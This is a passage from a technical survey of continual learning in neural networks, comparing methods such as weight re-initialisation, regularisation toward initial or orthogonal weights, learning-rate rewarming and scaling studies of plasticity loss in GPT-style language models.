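Jung and colleagues' ablation on CIFAR-100, which removed parts of the method, is more informative about re-initialisation. They measured plasticity as accuracy on each new task relative to ordinary training without a penalty, and stability as the final accuracy on each task relative to its best. The full method hardly forgot anything. Cutting the outgoing weights improved stability at a similar level of plasticity, and the fresh incoming weights improved plasticity at a similar level of stability. Without the fresh weights, the method did about as well as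 with no re-initialisation at all, because many units had zero gradients and stayed unused.

When each unused unit had a 50% chance of being re-initialised, early tasks took up too much of the network and performance on later tasks suffered. With a 10% chance, early tasks had too few units. The final average accuracy was the same in both cases.

They also trained an agent on eight Atari games in a row, with 10 million steps per game and no return to earlier ones. Its total score was about three times that of EWC and Memory Aware Synapses, and five times that of ordinary training. Re-initialisation can't account for all of this advantage, because the agent also learned the first game much better than an ordinarily trained agent did, before any reset.

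This is the closest available test of a consolidation penalty with and without re-initialisation, but its penalty differs considerably from EWC's. Evidence on EWC itself is thin. A direct test would train the same network with EWC twice, re-initialise unused units in only one of the runs, and compare accuracy on old and new tasks. Ideally, a third run would re-initialise the same number of important units. If the analysis above is right, this run would learn the new task no better and would temporarily perform worse on the old one.

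### Rewinding or perturbing spare weights

Spare weights need not return to random values. Vijayan, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *TriRE*, send them back to a partly trained state. Their method keeps a small store of old examples and a growing set of protected weights, and it handles each task in three stages:

1. Retain: the unprotected weights learn the new task while the protected ones train on stored examples. The program then selects the most active units and the most important of their weights. A weight's importance combines its size with the sizes of its gradients on new and stored data.
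2. Revise: the program fine-tunes the network at a much lower learning rate, using both new and stored examples, and adds the selected weights to the protected set.
3. Rewind: the remaining weights return to values saved partway through the first stage, and then train on the current task for a few more passes.

The rewound weights keep some general features but lose the final adjustments to the current task. The protected weights continue to train on stored examples and can still change, so the protection is looser than in methods that freeze weights.

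TriRE beat other replay methods by almost 14% on a sequence of Tiny ImageNet tasks where the network had to choose among all the classes seen so far, and it was at least twice as accurate as methods that rely on a penalty. In a CIFAR-100 test where the network had to choose only among the classes of one task, TriRE beat methods that reserve weights for each task by at least 7% in relative terms. These gains come from the whole method, which also includes replay and an average of past weights, so they are weak evidence of how much the rewinding helps.

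Utility-based perturbed gradient descent, which Elsayed and Mahmood introduced in 2024, makes small changes at every step instead of occasional resets. It gives each weight a utility U between 0 and 1, based on an estimate of how much the loss would rise if that weight were removed. The update is

w ← w − η × (gradient + noise) × (1 − U)

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a gradient of 0.2 and noise of 0.05, a weight with utility U = 0 moves by 0.025, and one with U = 0.9 moves by 0.0025. Useful weights therefore barely change, while useless ones receive the full gradient and enough noise to escape from a dead or duplicate state.

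Unlike a consolidation penalty, this protection has no anchor that pulls a weight back towards its old value. A weight with U = 0.99 that always receives the same gradient will move as far in 100 steps as an unprotected weight does in one. The protection also weakens if the utility falls, which can happen to an old task's weights when the data no longer include that task, as in the earlier example of the unit that detects wheels.

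### Learning in one network and storing in another

Another approach uses separate networks for learning new tasks and retaining old ones. In Progress and Compress, an active network learns the new task and can use features from a second network, the knowledge base. The knowledge base then learns to reproduce the active network's outputs through distillation, while online EWC protects what it learned from earlier tasks. Since the active network doesn't have to retain old tasks, it can start each new one from fresh weights.

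Reset and Distill applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It re-initialises the learning agent for every task, then distils the agent's behaviour into a separate network that also trains on stored examples of behaviour from earlier tasks. The learning agent keeps nothing from the previous task, which protects it from both misleading features and dead units.

However, the separation partly moves the original problem to the second network. In the one-weight example, a knowledge base with λF = 9 that is trained to copy a fresh learner stops at 0.1, as it would if it had trained on task B itself. Distillation can provide more informative targets than the original labels, but the penalty still pulls the weight towards its old value. Stored examples can help more, if the second network has enough capacity to fit them along with the new behaviour.

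*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* proposes the Hare and Tortoise method, which uses a fast network trained by gradient descent and a slow network whose weights are a running average of the fast one's. At intervals, the fast network's weights are reset to the slow network's. If the slow network keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, a change that lasts ten steps moves it only about 1% of the way towards the fast network's new weights, so the next reset removes most of that change. After 1,000 steps on a new task, however, the slow network has moved 63% of the way, so the method does not protect an old task during long training on a new one.

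*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* uses a chain of copies of the weights for successor features, each slower to change than the last. Successor features predict how much an agent will encounter each feature of its environment. Combining these predictions with the reward for each feature gives the value of an action. Only the fastest copy learns from experience, and neighbouring copies continually pull each other closer.

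The chain works like a row of connected beakers, each wider than the last, in which water flows from higher levels to lower ones. Suppose the fast copy of a weight has risen to 1, while the next copy is at 0 and has ten times the capacity. If a tenth of the difference flows out of the first beaker at each step, the levels after one step are 0.9 and 0.01. With only these two beakers and no further learning, both would settle at about 0.09, so most of a brief change disappears. Each slower copy therefore pulls the faster one back after a brief change, but gradually rises to meet it if the new conditions last.

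Chua, Precup and Richards tested this chain in environments that changed gradually. In one, an agent moved through four rooms with a slippery floor, simulated by sometimes replacing its chosen action with a random one. In the other, simulated bodies changed mass as they learned to walk or run. Both EWC and the chain of copies, applied to ordinary value estimates, did better than randomly re-initialising the last layer halfway through training. With the simulated bodies, both also did better than continual backpropagation. Applying the chain to successor features worked best when the humanoid's mass changed moderately or severely, but applying it to ordinary value estimates worked better when the change was mild.

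Slower copies seemed to matter, since six or nine copies worked better than three. Extra capacity did not explain the result, because enlarging the competing networks failed to match it. But the study compared protection with re-initialisation and never combined them. It measured overall performance rather than plasticity, with five runs per method. Its conditions also often returned to earlier values, which favours methods that retain earlier learning. The results therefore leave open whether re-initialising some weights would help a protected network.

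### Resets when old data are plentiful

All these designs assume that old examples are scarce. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, argue that this assumption is often unrealistic. By their figures, storing a terabyte of data costs less than $25 a month, while renting a machine with eight A100 processors can cost more than $30 an hour. They argue that if a network can replay much of its old data, forgetting becomes a smaller problem and plasticity becomes the bottleneck.

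Replay can slow new learning even when the network is undamaged. On the last of ten equal tasks, with all the old data stored, only a tenth of the examples are new. The network already fits the old examples, so they contribute almost no gradient at first, and the average gradient is about a tenth of the new task's gradient. As the weights move, the gradients from the old examples grow and pull them back. In the one-weight example with equal curvatures, giving 90% of the loss to task A and 10% to task B puts the minimum at 0.1, the same place as a penalty with λF = 9. A reset would not change that minimum either.

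Cho and colleagues found that accuracy on new tasks generally fell as the store of old examples grew. This is weaker evidence of lost plasticity than it seems, because a network with few old examples tends to predict the newest classes too often, which raises its score on the new task, and a larger store removes this bias. Their measurements of training loss are more convincing. A network that learned 20 CIFAR-100 tasks in turn, with all the old data available, had more difficulty fitting the data than networks that started each task from random weights.

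Starting again is only worthwhile if enough of the old data remains. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Cho and colleagues compared replay from the old weights with training from random weights on the same stored and new examples:

| Share of old data stored | Old weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| 20% | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 60% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 75.7% | 78.9% |

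With up to 40% of the data, the knowledge in the old weights helped more than the plasticity of fresh ones, but fresh weights did better with 60% or more. The exact crossover will depend on the dataset and the amount of training.

Their own method, Weight Space Consolidation, is meant to avoid starting again. It trains the model on new and stored examples for a warm-up period, then scores each weight by multiplying the size of its average gradient by its average squared gradient. The 20% of weights with the highest scores stay as they are. The others move halfway back to their values at the end of the previous task, so a weight that has gone from 0.4 to 0.6 moves to 0.5. For the rest of training, the method keeps a running average of the weights, which becomes the final model.

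Although Cho and colleagues call the halfway step a reset that restores plasticity, it uses no fresh random values. It moves weights towards their old values, much as a consolidation penalty would. Their tests suggest that averaging the weights is the more important part:

| Method, with replay | 20 old images per class (4%) | 200 (40%) | 500 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay alone | 48.6% | 71.6% | 77.0% |
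| Shrink and perturb | 48.3% | 70.3% | 76.1% |
| Continual backpropagation | 47.2% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| Halfway step only | 48.7% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| Averaging only | 50.2% | 72.3% | 77.9% |
| Halfway step and averaging | 52.0% | 73.6% | 78.3% |

On its own, the halfway step did no better than replay, except for a negligible gain with the smallest store. It helped when combined with averaging, but added only 0.3 percentage points when all the old data was available. Using random values instead of the halfway step did not improve on plain replay at any of these store sizes. Without any stored images, the full method reached 29.8%, against 26.1% for ordinary training, so it cannot replace old data.

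The language-model test used an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 and TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes summarising meetings, writing code and answering science questions. Cho and colleagues compared their method with replay and with several ways of merging models. Online averaging merges the models as training proceeds, while task arithmetic adds up the weight changes from separately stored models. The table gives the average score across the eight tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

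| Share of old data stored | Replay | Online averaging | Task arithmetic | Weight Space Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Fine-tuning without any replay scored 0.35. Weight Space Consolidation did best once the store held 40% or more of the old data, but it beat the best merging method by only 0.01 or 0.02. Its advantage over replay was larger but uneven, and with 60% of the data it came entirely from two tasks. Weight Space Consolidation scored 0.57 to replay's 0.13 on classifying statements about monetary policy, and 0.47 to 0.18 on science questions. Across the other six tasks, replay was slightly ahead. Unlike with images, replay did not steadily improve with more old data, so the results only modestly support the idea that plasticity was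 the bottleneck.

### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Richard Sutton, who co-authored the work on continual backpropagation, is much more optimistic. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. The podcast's summary credits the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but Sutton also proposes giving each weight its own learned step size, which would be tiny for most weights. The network would also keep generating new random units and testing whether they are useful, as continual backpropagation does.

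This proposal prevents forgetting mainly through its step sizes. Suppose an old task depends on θ₁ but not on θ₂, and the new task needs θ₁ + θ₂ to rise from 0 to 1. Both weights receive the same gradient, so they share the change in proportion to their step sizes. With step sizes of 0.001 for θ₁ and 0.1 for θ₂, θ₁ moves by only about 0.01 and θ₂ by about 0.99. Fresh units help by providing free weights like θ₂ that can learn.

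The protection fails if solving the new task requires changing θ₁. A small step size then delays the change but, unlike a penalty, doesn't limit it. The learned step sizes for weights an old task needs must also stay small while that task is absent. If the algorithm adjusts step sizes using recent data alone, it may lose the information about which weights those are.

The experiments so far do not show that continual backpropagation alone prevents forgetting. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* presents it as a remedy for loss of plasticity, which is a different problem. In Cho and colleagues' tests, adding it to replay lowered accuracy at all three memory sizes, and in the simulated bodies with changing mass it did worse than EWC. Neither experiment included learned step sizes, so neither tests Sutton's full proposal. Jung and colleagues' results offer some support for the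 general idea, since their network learned new tasks with almost no forgetting by strongly protecting useful units and giving unused ones fresh weights.

Sutton says the pair hope to combine the two parts well "in the next couple years". Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, adds that developers would have to train a new language model from scratch with these algorithms, so that it learned how to adjust its step sizes along with everything else. Using them to update an existing model would not be enough, he says.

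## Preserving plasticity without re-initialisation

A network that stays close to a trainable state doesn't need a reset. Some remedies keep it there by making a small correction at every training step, and others by changing the network's design. Each targets one of the causes of lost plasticity described earlier. Most of the experiments measured only how well the network learned new tasks.

### Limiting the size of the weights

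Weight decay, the simplest form of L2 regularisation, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. This stops weights from growing without limit, but it shrinks useful and useless weights alike. If a task's loss is ½(θ − 1)² and the decay acts like an extra loss of 0.05θ², the weight settles at 0.91 instead of 1.

Weight clipping changes only the weights that exceed a limit. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) bases each layer's limit on the range of its initial weights. A layer with 100 inputs starts with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, so clipping with a factor of 2 cuts any weight beyond ±0.2 back to that limit and leaves a weight of 0.15 unchanged.

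Elsayed and colleagues trained small networks on streams of a million images, showing each image once. When they reshuffled the pixels every 5,000 images, almost every remedy maintained performance. In two other tests they shuffled only the labels, so the network could reuse the features it had learned. In these tests, accuracy held steady with shrink and perturb or a pull towards the initial weights, but it kept rising only with weight clipping. They suggest that the other methods move useful weights away from their learned values, so the network has to relearn them. The rising accuracy is indirect evidence that clipping preserves old features, since they did not test the network again on earlier labellings.

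Clipping also helped after a warm start. A residual network trained on one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other generalised worse than one trained on the whole dataset at once. Clipping the weights once, between the two halves, closed the gap.

Soft weight rescaling shrinks a whole layer at a time. Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, measure the size n of a layer's weight matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. After each update, they multiply the matrix by

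c = (r × n₀ + (1 − r) × n) / n

where n₀ is the initial size and r is a small constant. If n₀ = 10, n = 20 and r = 0.01, then c is 0.995 and the size falls to 19.9. They prove that the size stays bounded if no single gradient step can change n² by more than a fixed amount B. The bound is n₀ + √B/r, which is 20 in this example if B = 0.01.

The method also adjusts the biases so that the network's predictions don't change. If it multiplies the first layer's weights by 0.9 and the second's by 0.8, it multiplies the first layer's biases by 0.9 and the second's by 0.72. In a two-layer ReLU network, every class score is then 72% of its old value, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. Rescaling also can't revive a dead ReLU, because a negative pre-activation multiplied by a positive number is still negative.

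Oh and colleagues compared rescaling with shrink and perturb on VGG-16, a large convolutional network, as its training data grew in ten stages. Shrink and perturb did better at first, but rescaling overtook it about halfway through and avoided the drop in accuracy after each reset. In another test, the network was trained on only the newest tenth of the data at each stage, and its test accuracy didn't fall between stages with rescaling. This is weak evidence about forgetting, because every tenth was a random sample of the same classes.

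Rescaling can hold learning back when the learning rate falls during training. The updates become smaller while the shrinkage stays just as strong, so the weights fall back towards their initial size. In ordinary training of a small network on CIFAR-10 with a falling learning rate, rescaling reached 69.3%, compared with 73.0% for L2 regularisation. Updating the target size n₀ whenever the learning rate fell raised rescaling's result to 72.7%. With VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, however, rescaling reached 52.2% even without that correction, compared with 40.8% for L2.

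### Pulling weights back to their starting values

Regenerative regularisation, also called L2 Init, adds this term to the loss:

ρ|θ − θ₀|²

Here θ₀ denotes the network's initial random weights and ρ sets the strength of the regularisation. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) introduced this method as a gradual alternative to resets.

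Regenerative regularisation has the same form as a consolidation penalty but a different anchor. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls weights towards the old solution to preserve what the network has learned. Regenerative regularisation instead pulls all the weights equally towards a state from which the network could learn easily, which Kumar and colleagues call "remembering how to learn".

The dead ReLU from earlier shows why it matters which values a regulariser pulls the parameters towards. The unit started with w = 1, b = 0 and v = 1, and died at w = −1, b = −2 and v = −1, where an input of 1 gives a pre-activation of −3. L2 regularisation pulls all three parameters towards zero. Halfway there the pre-activation is −1.5, and it never becomes positive. A pull towards the starting values raises it to −1 at the halfway point and to 0 after three-quarters of the distance, beyond which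 the unit is active again. Reaching that point takes about 1,400 steps with plain gradient descent and a pull that removes 0.1% of the remaining distance per step.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on five sequences of image tasks. It did at least as well as continual backpropagation on four of them, and did similarly against ReDo. With the Adam optimiser and L2 regularisation towards zero, the network lost much of its plasticity on three of the five. As described earlier, in Farias and Jozefiak's vision transformer, a pull towards the initial weights also did much better than replacing units.

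Unusually, Kumar and colleagues also measured forgetting, and they tried their penalty together with EWC. They trained networks on 20 permuted MNIST tasks, with five runs per method:

| Penalty | Average online accuracy | Change in a task's accuracy after one more task | Change by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerative regularisation | 81.1% | −11.3 points | −63.4 points |
| EWC | 75.8% | −7.8 points | −39.0 points |
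| Both | 80.0% | −7.8 points | −51.1 points |

Adding regenerative regularisation to EWC improved new learning by about four points but increased forgetting by twelve. The extra forgetting did not appear after a single further task, so it must have built up over the sequence.

If the current task doesn't use a weight, the only forces on it are the regenerative pull toward its initial value and the pull toward its value after task A. Suppose those values are 0 and 1, and the pulls have stiffness 1 and λF. The weight settles at 0.9 if λF is 9, but at 0.09 if λF is 0.1, which erases nearly all of the change from task A. A network trained on Permuted MNIST probably has many such weights. The edges of a digit image are almost always black, and each permutation moves those black pixels to new positions. A weight attached to a pixel that is always black in the current task gets no gradient from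 that task, even if the network needed the weight for an earlier one.

The second pull doesn't release a weight that EWC holds tightly, either. In the one-weight example with λF = 9, the weight settled at 0.1 although task B needed 1. Adding a pull of stiffness 1 towards a starting value of −0.5 moves it to about 0.05. So the gain in new learning probably came from weights that EWC held only loosely. Kumar and colleagues did not tune either penalty for this test. The table also has no run without a penalty, so we can't tell from it whether regenerative regularisation causes more forgetting than ordinary training does.

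### Keeping the weight matrices well conditioned

As the comparison with FIRE showed, shrinking a matrix leaves the ratio between its singular values unchanged, so controlling its overall size doesn't control that ratio.

Spectral regularisation limits the largest singular value. For each layer, Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, add the penalty

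(σ² − 1)² + |b|⁴

where σ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix and b is the vector of biases. They estimate σ cheaply by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, and find that one round per training step is enough.

On seven simulated-robot tasks, spectral regularisation matched the final performance of full resets overall, and it needed substantially less experience in five of them. Both versions used soft actor-critic with 16 updates per step and layer normalisation. When the replay buffer kept only the latest 250,000 steps, spectral regularisation did better than resets. This makes sense because an agent relies on its buffer to recover from a reset.

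Lewandowski and colleagues note that too much regularisation slows training on each task, while too little lets plasticity decline over many tasks. Spectral regularisation was less sensitive to the choice of regularisation strength than the other penalties they tried, which helps when future tasks are unknown and the strength can't be tuned on them.

Since this penalty looks only at the largest singular value, it is zero for diag(1, 0.01), although that matrix almost erases one direction. Parseval regularisation controls all the singular values. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, penalise

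|WWᵀ − sI|²

which is zero only if every row of W has a squared length of s and all the rows are at right angles. With s = 1, the penalty for diag(1, 0.01) is almost exactly 1.

In tests on 20 sequences of ten robot-arm tasks, with a million steps per task and three runs per sequence, agents trained with Parseval regularisation had higher success rates than those trained with layer normalisation, shrink and perturb, or regenerative regularisation. Penalising only the angles between rows of the weight matrices helped more than penalising only the rows' lengths, but the full penalty worked best. The full penalty increased running time by 1.8% to 11.4%.

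The constraint can also limit what a network learns. If no layer stretches its inputs, the output can't change quickly as the input changes, which some tasks require. Chung and colleagues loosened this limit by adding a learnable multiplier and bias for each unit, or a single learnable multiplier for the network's inputs. Either addition improved the results with Parseval regularisation but made the agent worse without it.

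### AdamO and the revival of dormant units

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (June 2026) uses almost the same penalty, with s = 1. Dynamical isometry means each layer passes on small changes without systematically stretching or shrinking them. The paper argues that this is the best state for a network before the next task is known, because gradient descent can then make similar progress in every direction.

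Its optimiser, AdamO, keeps the penalty separate from Adam's rescaling of gradients by their recent size. If a unit is dead, the penalty supplies its only gradient, and Adam would turn even a tiny pull into a full-sized step. For an active weight with a large task gradient, the same pull would hardly count. AdamO therefore calculates Adam's step a from the task gradient alone and adds the penalty's gradient r afterwards:

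θ ← θ − η(a + ρr)

The penalty can revive a dead unit because it links the unit's weights to those of its neighbours. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units without biases. The active unit has incoming weights (1, 0) and the dead one has (0, −1). Both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. For an input of (1, 0.5), the dead unit's pre-activation is −0.5.

Now suppose training on the task rotates the active unit's weights to (0.8, 0.6). The two weight vectors are no longer at right angles, so the penalty gives the dead unit a gradient even though the task loss does not. If the active unit's weights then stay fixed, the penalty rotates the dead unit's weights to (0.6, −0.8). The dead unit's pre-activation becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive, so it can learn from the task again.

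The penalty isn't guaranteed to revive dormant units. Like FIRE, it doesn't change a lone unit whose single weight is −1. It also doesn't act on biases, so it may not revive a unit with a very negative bias. In the experiments, though, it substantially reduced or reversed the build-up of dormant units.

AdamO beat ReDo and regenerative regularisation on 1,000 tasks with shuffled pixels and 200 tasks with random labels, and by narrower margins on 1,000 tasks with shuffled classes. In a reinforcement-learning test, agents cycled 20 times through four small arcade games, with the input channels reshuffled at each switch. An ordinary agent gradually stopped learning, while one with AdamO performed consistently. AdamO added a few percent to the running time and 4–5% to memory use. An overly strong penalty began to interfere with learning the task.

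None of these three spectral studies measured how well the networks still performed on old tasks. The penalties don't pull the weights toward an old solution, so they don't protect it. Rotating an entire weight matrix by 90 degrees leaves its singular values unchanged, so the penalty stays the same, even though the rotation could ruin performance on an old task.

### Activation functions and normalisation layers

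A simple way to keep units from dying is to use an activation function with a nonzero slope on both sides of zero. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. In the dead-unit example with a target of −9, this changes the gradient for w from zero to about −0.09, which is small but enough for the weight to start moving.

Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, argue that the choice of activation function is a primary means of preventing plasticity loss. They propose two smooth variants of the leaky ReLU and test them on image classes that arrive in stages and on simulated bodies under changing conditions. But in Chung and colleagues' robot-arm tests without Parseval regularisation, ReLU, tanh and several other functions did about equally well, so dead units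 were probably not the main problem there. Only MaxMin, which sorts pairs of pre-activations instead of setting any to zero, was noticeably better.

Another option, concatenated ReLU, takes the pre-activation z and passes on both max(0, z) and max(0, −z), so one of the two is active unless z is zero. This doubles the number of inputs to the next layer. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with Adam, it did well on four task sequences but lost plasticity completely on the fifth, which alternated between tasks with five classes and tasks with one.

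Layer normalisation can reactivate ReLU units that output zero. If three units have pre-activations of −1, −2 and −3, all three output zero. Normalising these values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 gives 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so one unit becomes active. The other two still output zero but receive some gradient, because their pre-activations affect the mean and variance used to normalise the active unit. On its own, layer normalisation prevented only part of the plasticity loss in Kumar and colleagues' tests with Adam.

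Normalisation layers work better when the weights also stay at a fixed size. Normalize-and-Project, a 2024 method, adds these layers and regularly rescales each weight matrix to its initial size. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* reports that adding ReDo, regenerative regularisation or shrink and perturb to this method made a negligible difference to how the methods compared. So replacing units may add little in a network that already uses normalisation and rescaling. There is little evidence on how any of these design changes affects forgetting.

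### Raising the learning rate again

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* defines an effective learning rate to account for how updates to a normalised network have less effect as its weights grow. For plain gradient descent, it is the learning rate divided by the squared size of the weights. For Adam, it is the learning rate divided by their size, so if the weights grow tenfold, the effective rate falls to a tenth.

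The paper's remedy is to hold the weights at their initial size and raise the learning rate when the data change, then gradually lower it again. A program can time the increase by detecting a shift in the loss. The higher rate can make gradient descent unstable near an old solution, so the network leaves it. Lowering the rate then lets the network settle into a new one.

The idea came from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to generalise. In a small transformer learning modular addition, raising the learning rate to 0.01 triggered generalisation even after several hundred thousand steps at a low rate, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

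The same approach closed the warm-start gap on CIFAR-10. Networks trained first on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and then on the full set all ended with the same accuracy on unseen data. Raising the rate without controlling the size of the weights worked less well.

The paper also compared the method with resets in Atari games, using an agent that made one update for every four steps. Performance dipped after each rise in the learning rate, but it recovered faster than after a reset and ended higher in most games. But lowering the learning rate once, without raising it again, did about as well. With more updates per step, repeated rises caused instability in some games. The best results came from ten cycles early in training followed by a constant rate.

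A high learning rate is hard to combine with a strong consolidation penalty, because heavily penalised weights diverge at high rates unless the program applies the penalty in a separate update. Raising the rate is also meant to overwrite old features. The warm-start tests kept all the old images in the training data, so they don't show how much a network would forget without them.

### A baseline that measures both learning and memory

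Künzel, Jaziri and Ramesh (2025), in *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks*, combine one change aimed at plasticity with another aimed at stability. The first is an activation function called ReLUDown:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 3)

This activation function behaves like a ReLU down to −3, but below that point its output decreases as the input decreases. A pre-activation of −5 gives an output of −2 and a gradient of 1. A unit whose pre-activations drift below −3 can therefore still learn, although one whose pre-activations all lie between −3 and 0 gets no gradient.

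The second change gradually reduces the gradients that reach the earlier layers, which are more likely to hold features that many tasks share. After n tasks, a layer receives this share of its normal gradient:

1 − 0.15l × (1 − 1.005⁻ⁿ)

The layer number l is 0 for the output layer and 5 for the first layer. The first layer gets about 71% of its gradient after 100 tasks and about a quarter after 1,000, while the output layer always gets its full gradient. Like the small step sizes that Sutton proposes, this slows changes to old features but doesn't limit how much those features can eventually change.

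Künzel and colleagues ran the combination on 5,000 Continual ImageNet tasks, without access to old images. They measured plasticity as accuracy on each new task just after training, and stability as average accuracy on the previous ten tasks. For the stability test, they restored the output layer saved for each task.

On new tasks, the baseline did about as well as continual backpropagation, and both stayed close to the performance of a network re-initialised for each task. Accuracy on the previous ten tasks rose during training as the early layers changed more slowly. A third method, generative replay, trains a second network to imitate old images. The method retained the first tasks well, but its scores on recent tasks later fell because it was losing plasticity and no longer learned them well in the first place.

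This measure covers only ten tasks in a sequence of 5,000. Continual backpropagation also held steady on it, yet Künzel and colleagues report that it catastrophically forgot older tasks. They give no comparable result for their own method. Their method took 35% longer to train than an ordinary ReLU network, compared with 26% for continual backpropagation and 81% for generative replay.

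## Plasticity loss and its remedies in language models

Most of the networks described so far were small and learned from images or simulated bodies. Developers usually train a language model first on a vast body of general text (pretraining) and then on narrower data (fine-tuning). The earlier tests of plasticity in language models were short or artificial. GPT-0.1B, the model on which FIRE worked well, went through only two phases of training, and Farias and Jozefiak's small transformer learned a reshuffled Shakespeare play.

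### Eight languages in rotation

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained ordinary GPT-style models on real text for much longer. Each task was to predict the next token in 5 billion tokens of one language. The languages came in the order English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then the cycle repeated with fresh samples. Each cycle used 40 billion tokens, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens. The researchers added no penalty to keep the weights near their old values, and they reset the optimiser's state at every switch, so out-of-date optimiser state can't explain a decline.

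After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a probe task, which was 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language unrelated to the other eight. They measured the copy's loss on unseen Vietnamese text about 100 times during each probe and used the area under the loss curve as the score. Suppose one copy's loss runs 5, 3.5, 3, 3, 3 and another's runs 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3. Both end at 3, but the first averages 3.5 and the second 4, so the first has the smaller area and learned faster. They expressed each model's score as a percentage change from its score after the first cycle.

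In the two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million weights, learning got worse right after the first cycle. Larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because some of what they learned from the other languages carried over. The area shrank by 0.5% in a model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% in the largest, with 314 million. Eventually, the larger models began to get worse too.

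These changes are small, and the language a model had seen last could matter as much. The smallest model's Vietnamese score was 3.03 after training only on English and 3.08 after training only on Russian, a difference of 1.7%. A model whose ability to learn has started to decline can still learn better than it did at the start. The model with 27 million weights began to decline after about 80 billion tokens but did not return to its first-cycle score until 320 billion.

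### When the decline begins

To locate each turning point more precisely, the researchers added probes after Chinese and German, which affect the Vietnamese score about as much as Russian does. They then averaged neighbouring measurements and found the lowest point of the curve. The sizes below exclude the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each vocabulary token.

| Weights | Tasks before the decline | Tokens before the decline |
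|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |

For a model with P weights, they estimate that the decline begins after T tasks, where

T = 0.000013 × P^0.827

Making a model ten times larger would therefore delay the decline by a factor of about 6.7. The formula predicts a decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that extra size brings diminishing returns and can't prevent plasticity loss by itself.

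The delay is clear from the data, but the diminishing returns are less certain. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, and an exponent of 1, which would mean that the delay grows in proportion to model size, is less than two standard errors from the estimate. Only one of the eight models has more than 106 million weights. The models are also far smaller than those in common use. DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in 2024, has 671 billion weights, more than 2,000 times as many as the largest model here, although it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The data do not justify relying on the formula at that scale.

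*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also found that larger language models lose plasticity more slowly. On its measure of training time, a model with 70 million weights reached the limit of its plasticity at about 3,200, while models with 160 million and 410 million weights had not reached theirs by 6,000 and 8,000 respectively. The paper describes learning as requiring both free sites in the network and a strong enough drive to use them, so increasing a weak drive helps only if free sites remain.

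The Vietnamese score depends partly on how well a model's existing features suit Vietnamese, because suitable features lower its starting loss. The decline could therefore partly mean that these features became less useful, so we can't tell from it whether the model has become hard to train. One way to separate the two explanations would be to train the same copies on randomly shuffled text, where no earlier feature could help or interfere.

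### No task switches, and no single cause

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. The models' ability to learn Vietnamese still declined eventually, though later in the larger ones. The model with 27 million weights fell back to its initial score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages were presented in turn. This supports Liu and Mou's argument that abrupt switches exaggerate plasticity loss, but it also shows that the loss can occur without them.

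The researchers then looked inside the networks for a cause. The average size of the weights generally grew, as in the permuted MNIST experiments, but the timing did not match the decline in learning. In the model with 53 million weights, the average grew throughout the first seven cycles, while learning was still improving. In the model with 106 million weights, it shrank for 12 cycles after learning had begun to get worse.

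Dormant units did not track the loss of plasticity either. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, their share stopped growing after the fifth cycle while learning continued to decline. In the larger models, dormant units came to make up more than 95% of one layer (53 million parameters) and almost 80% of one layer (106 million parameters).

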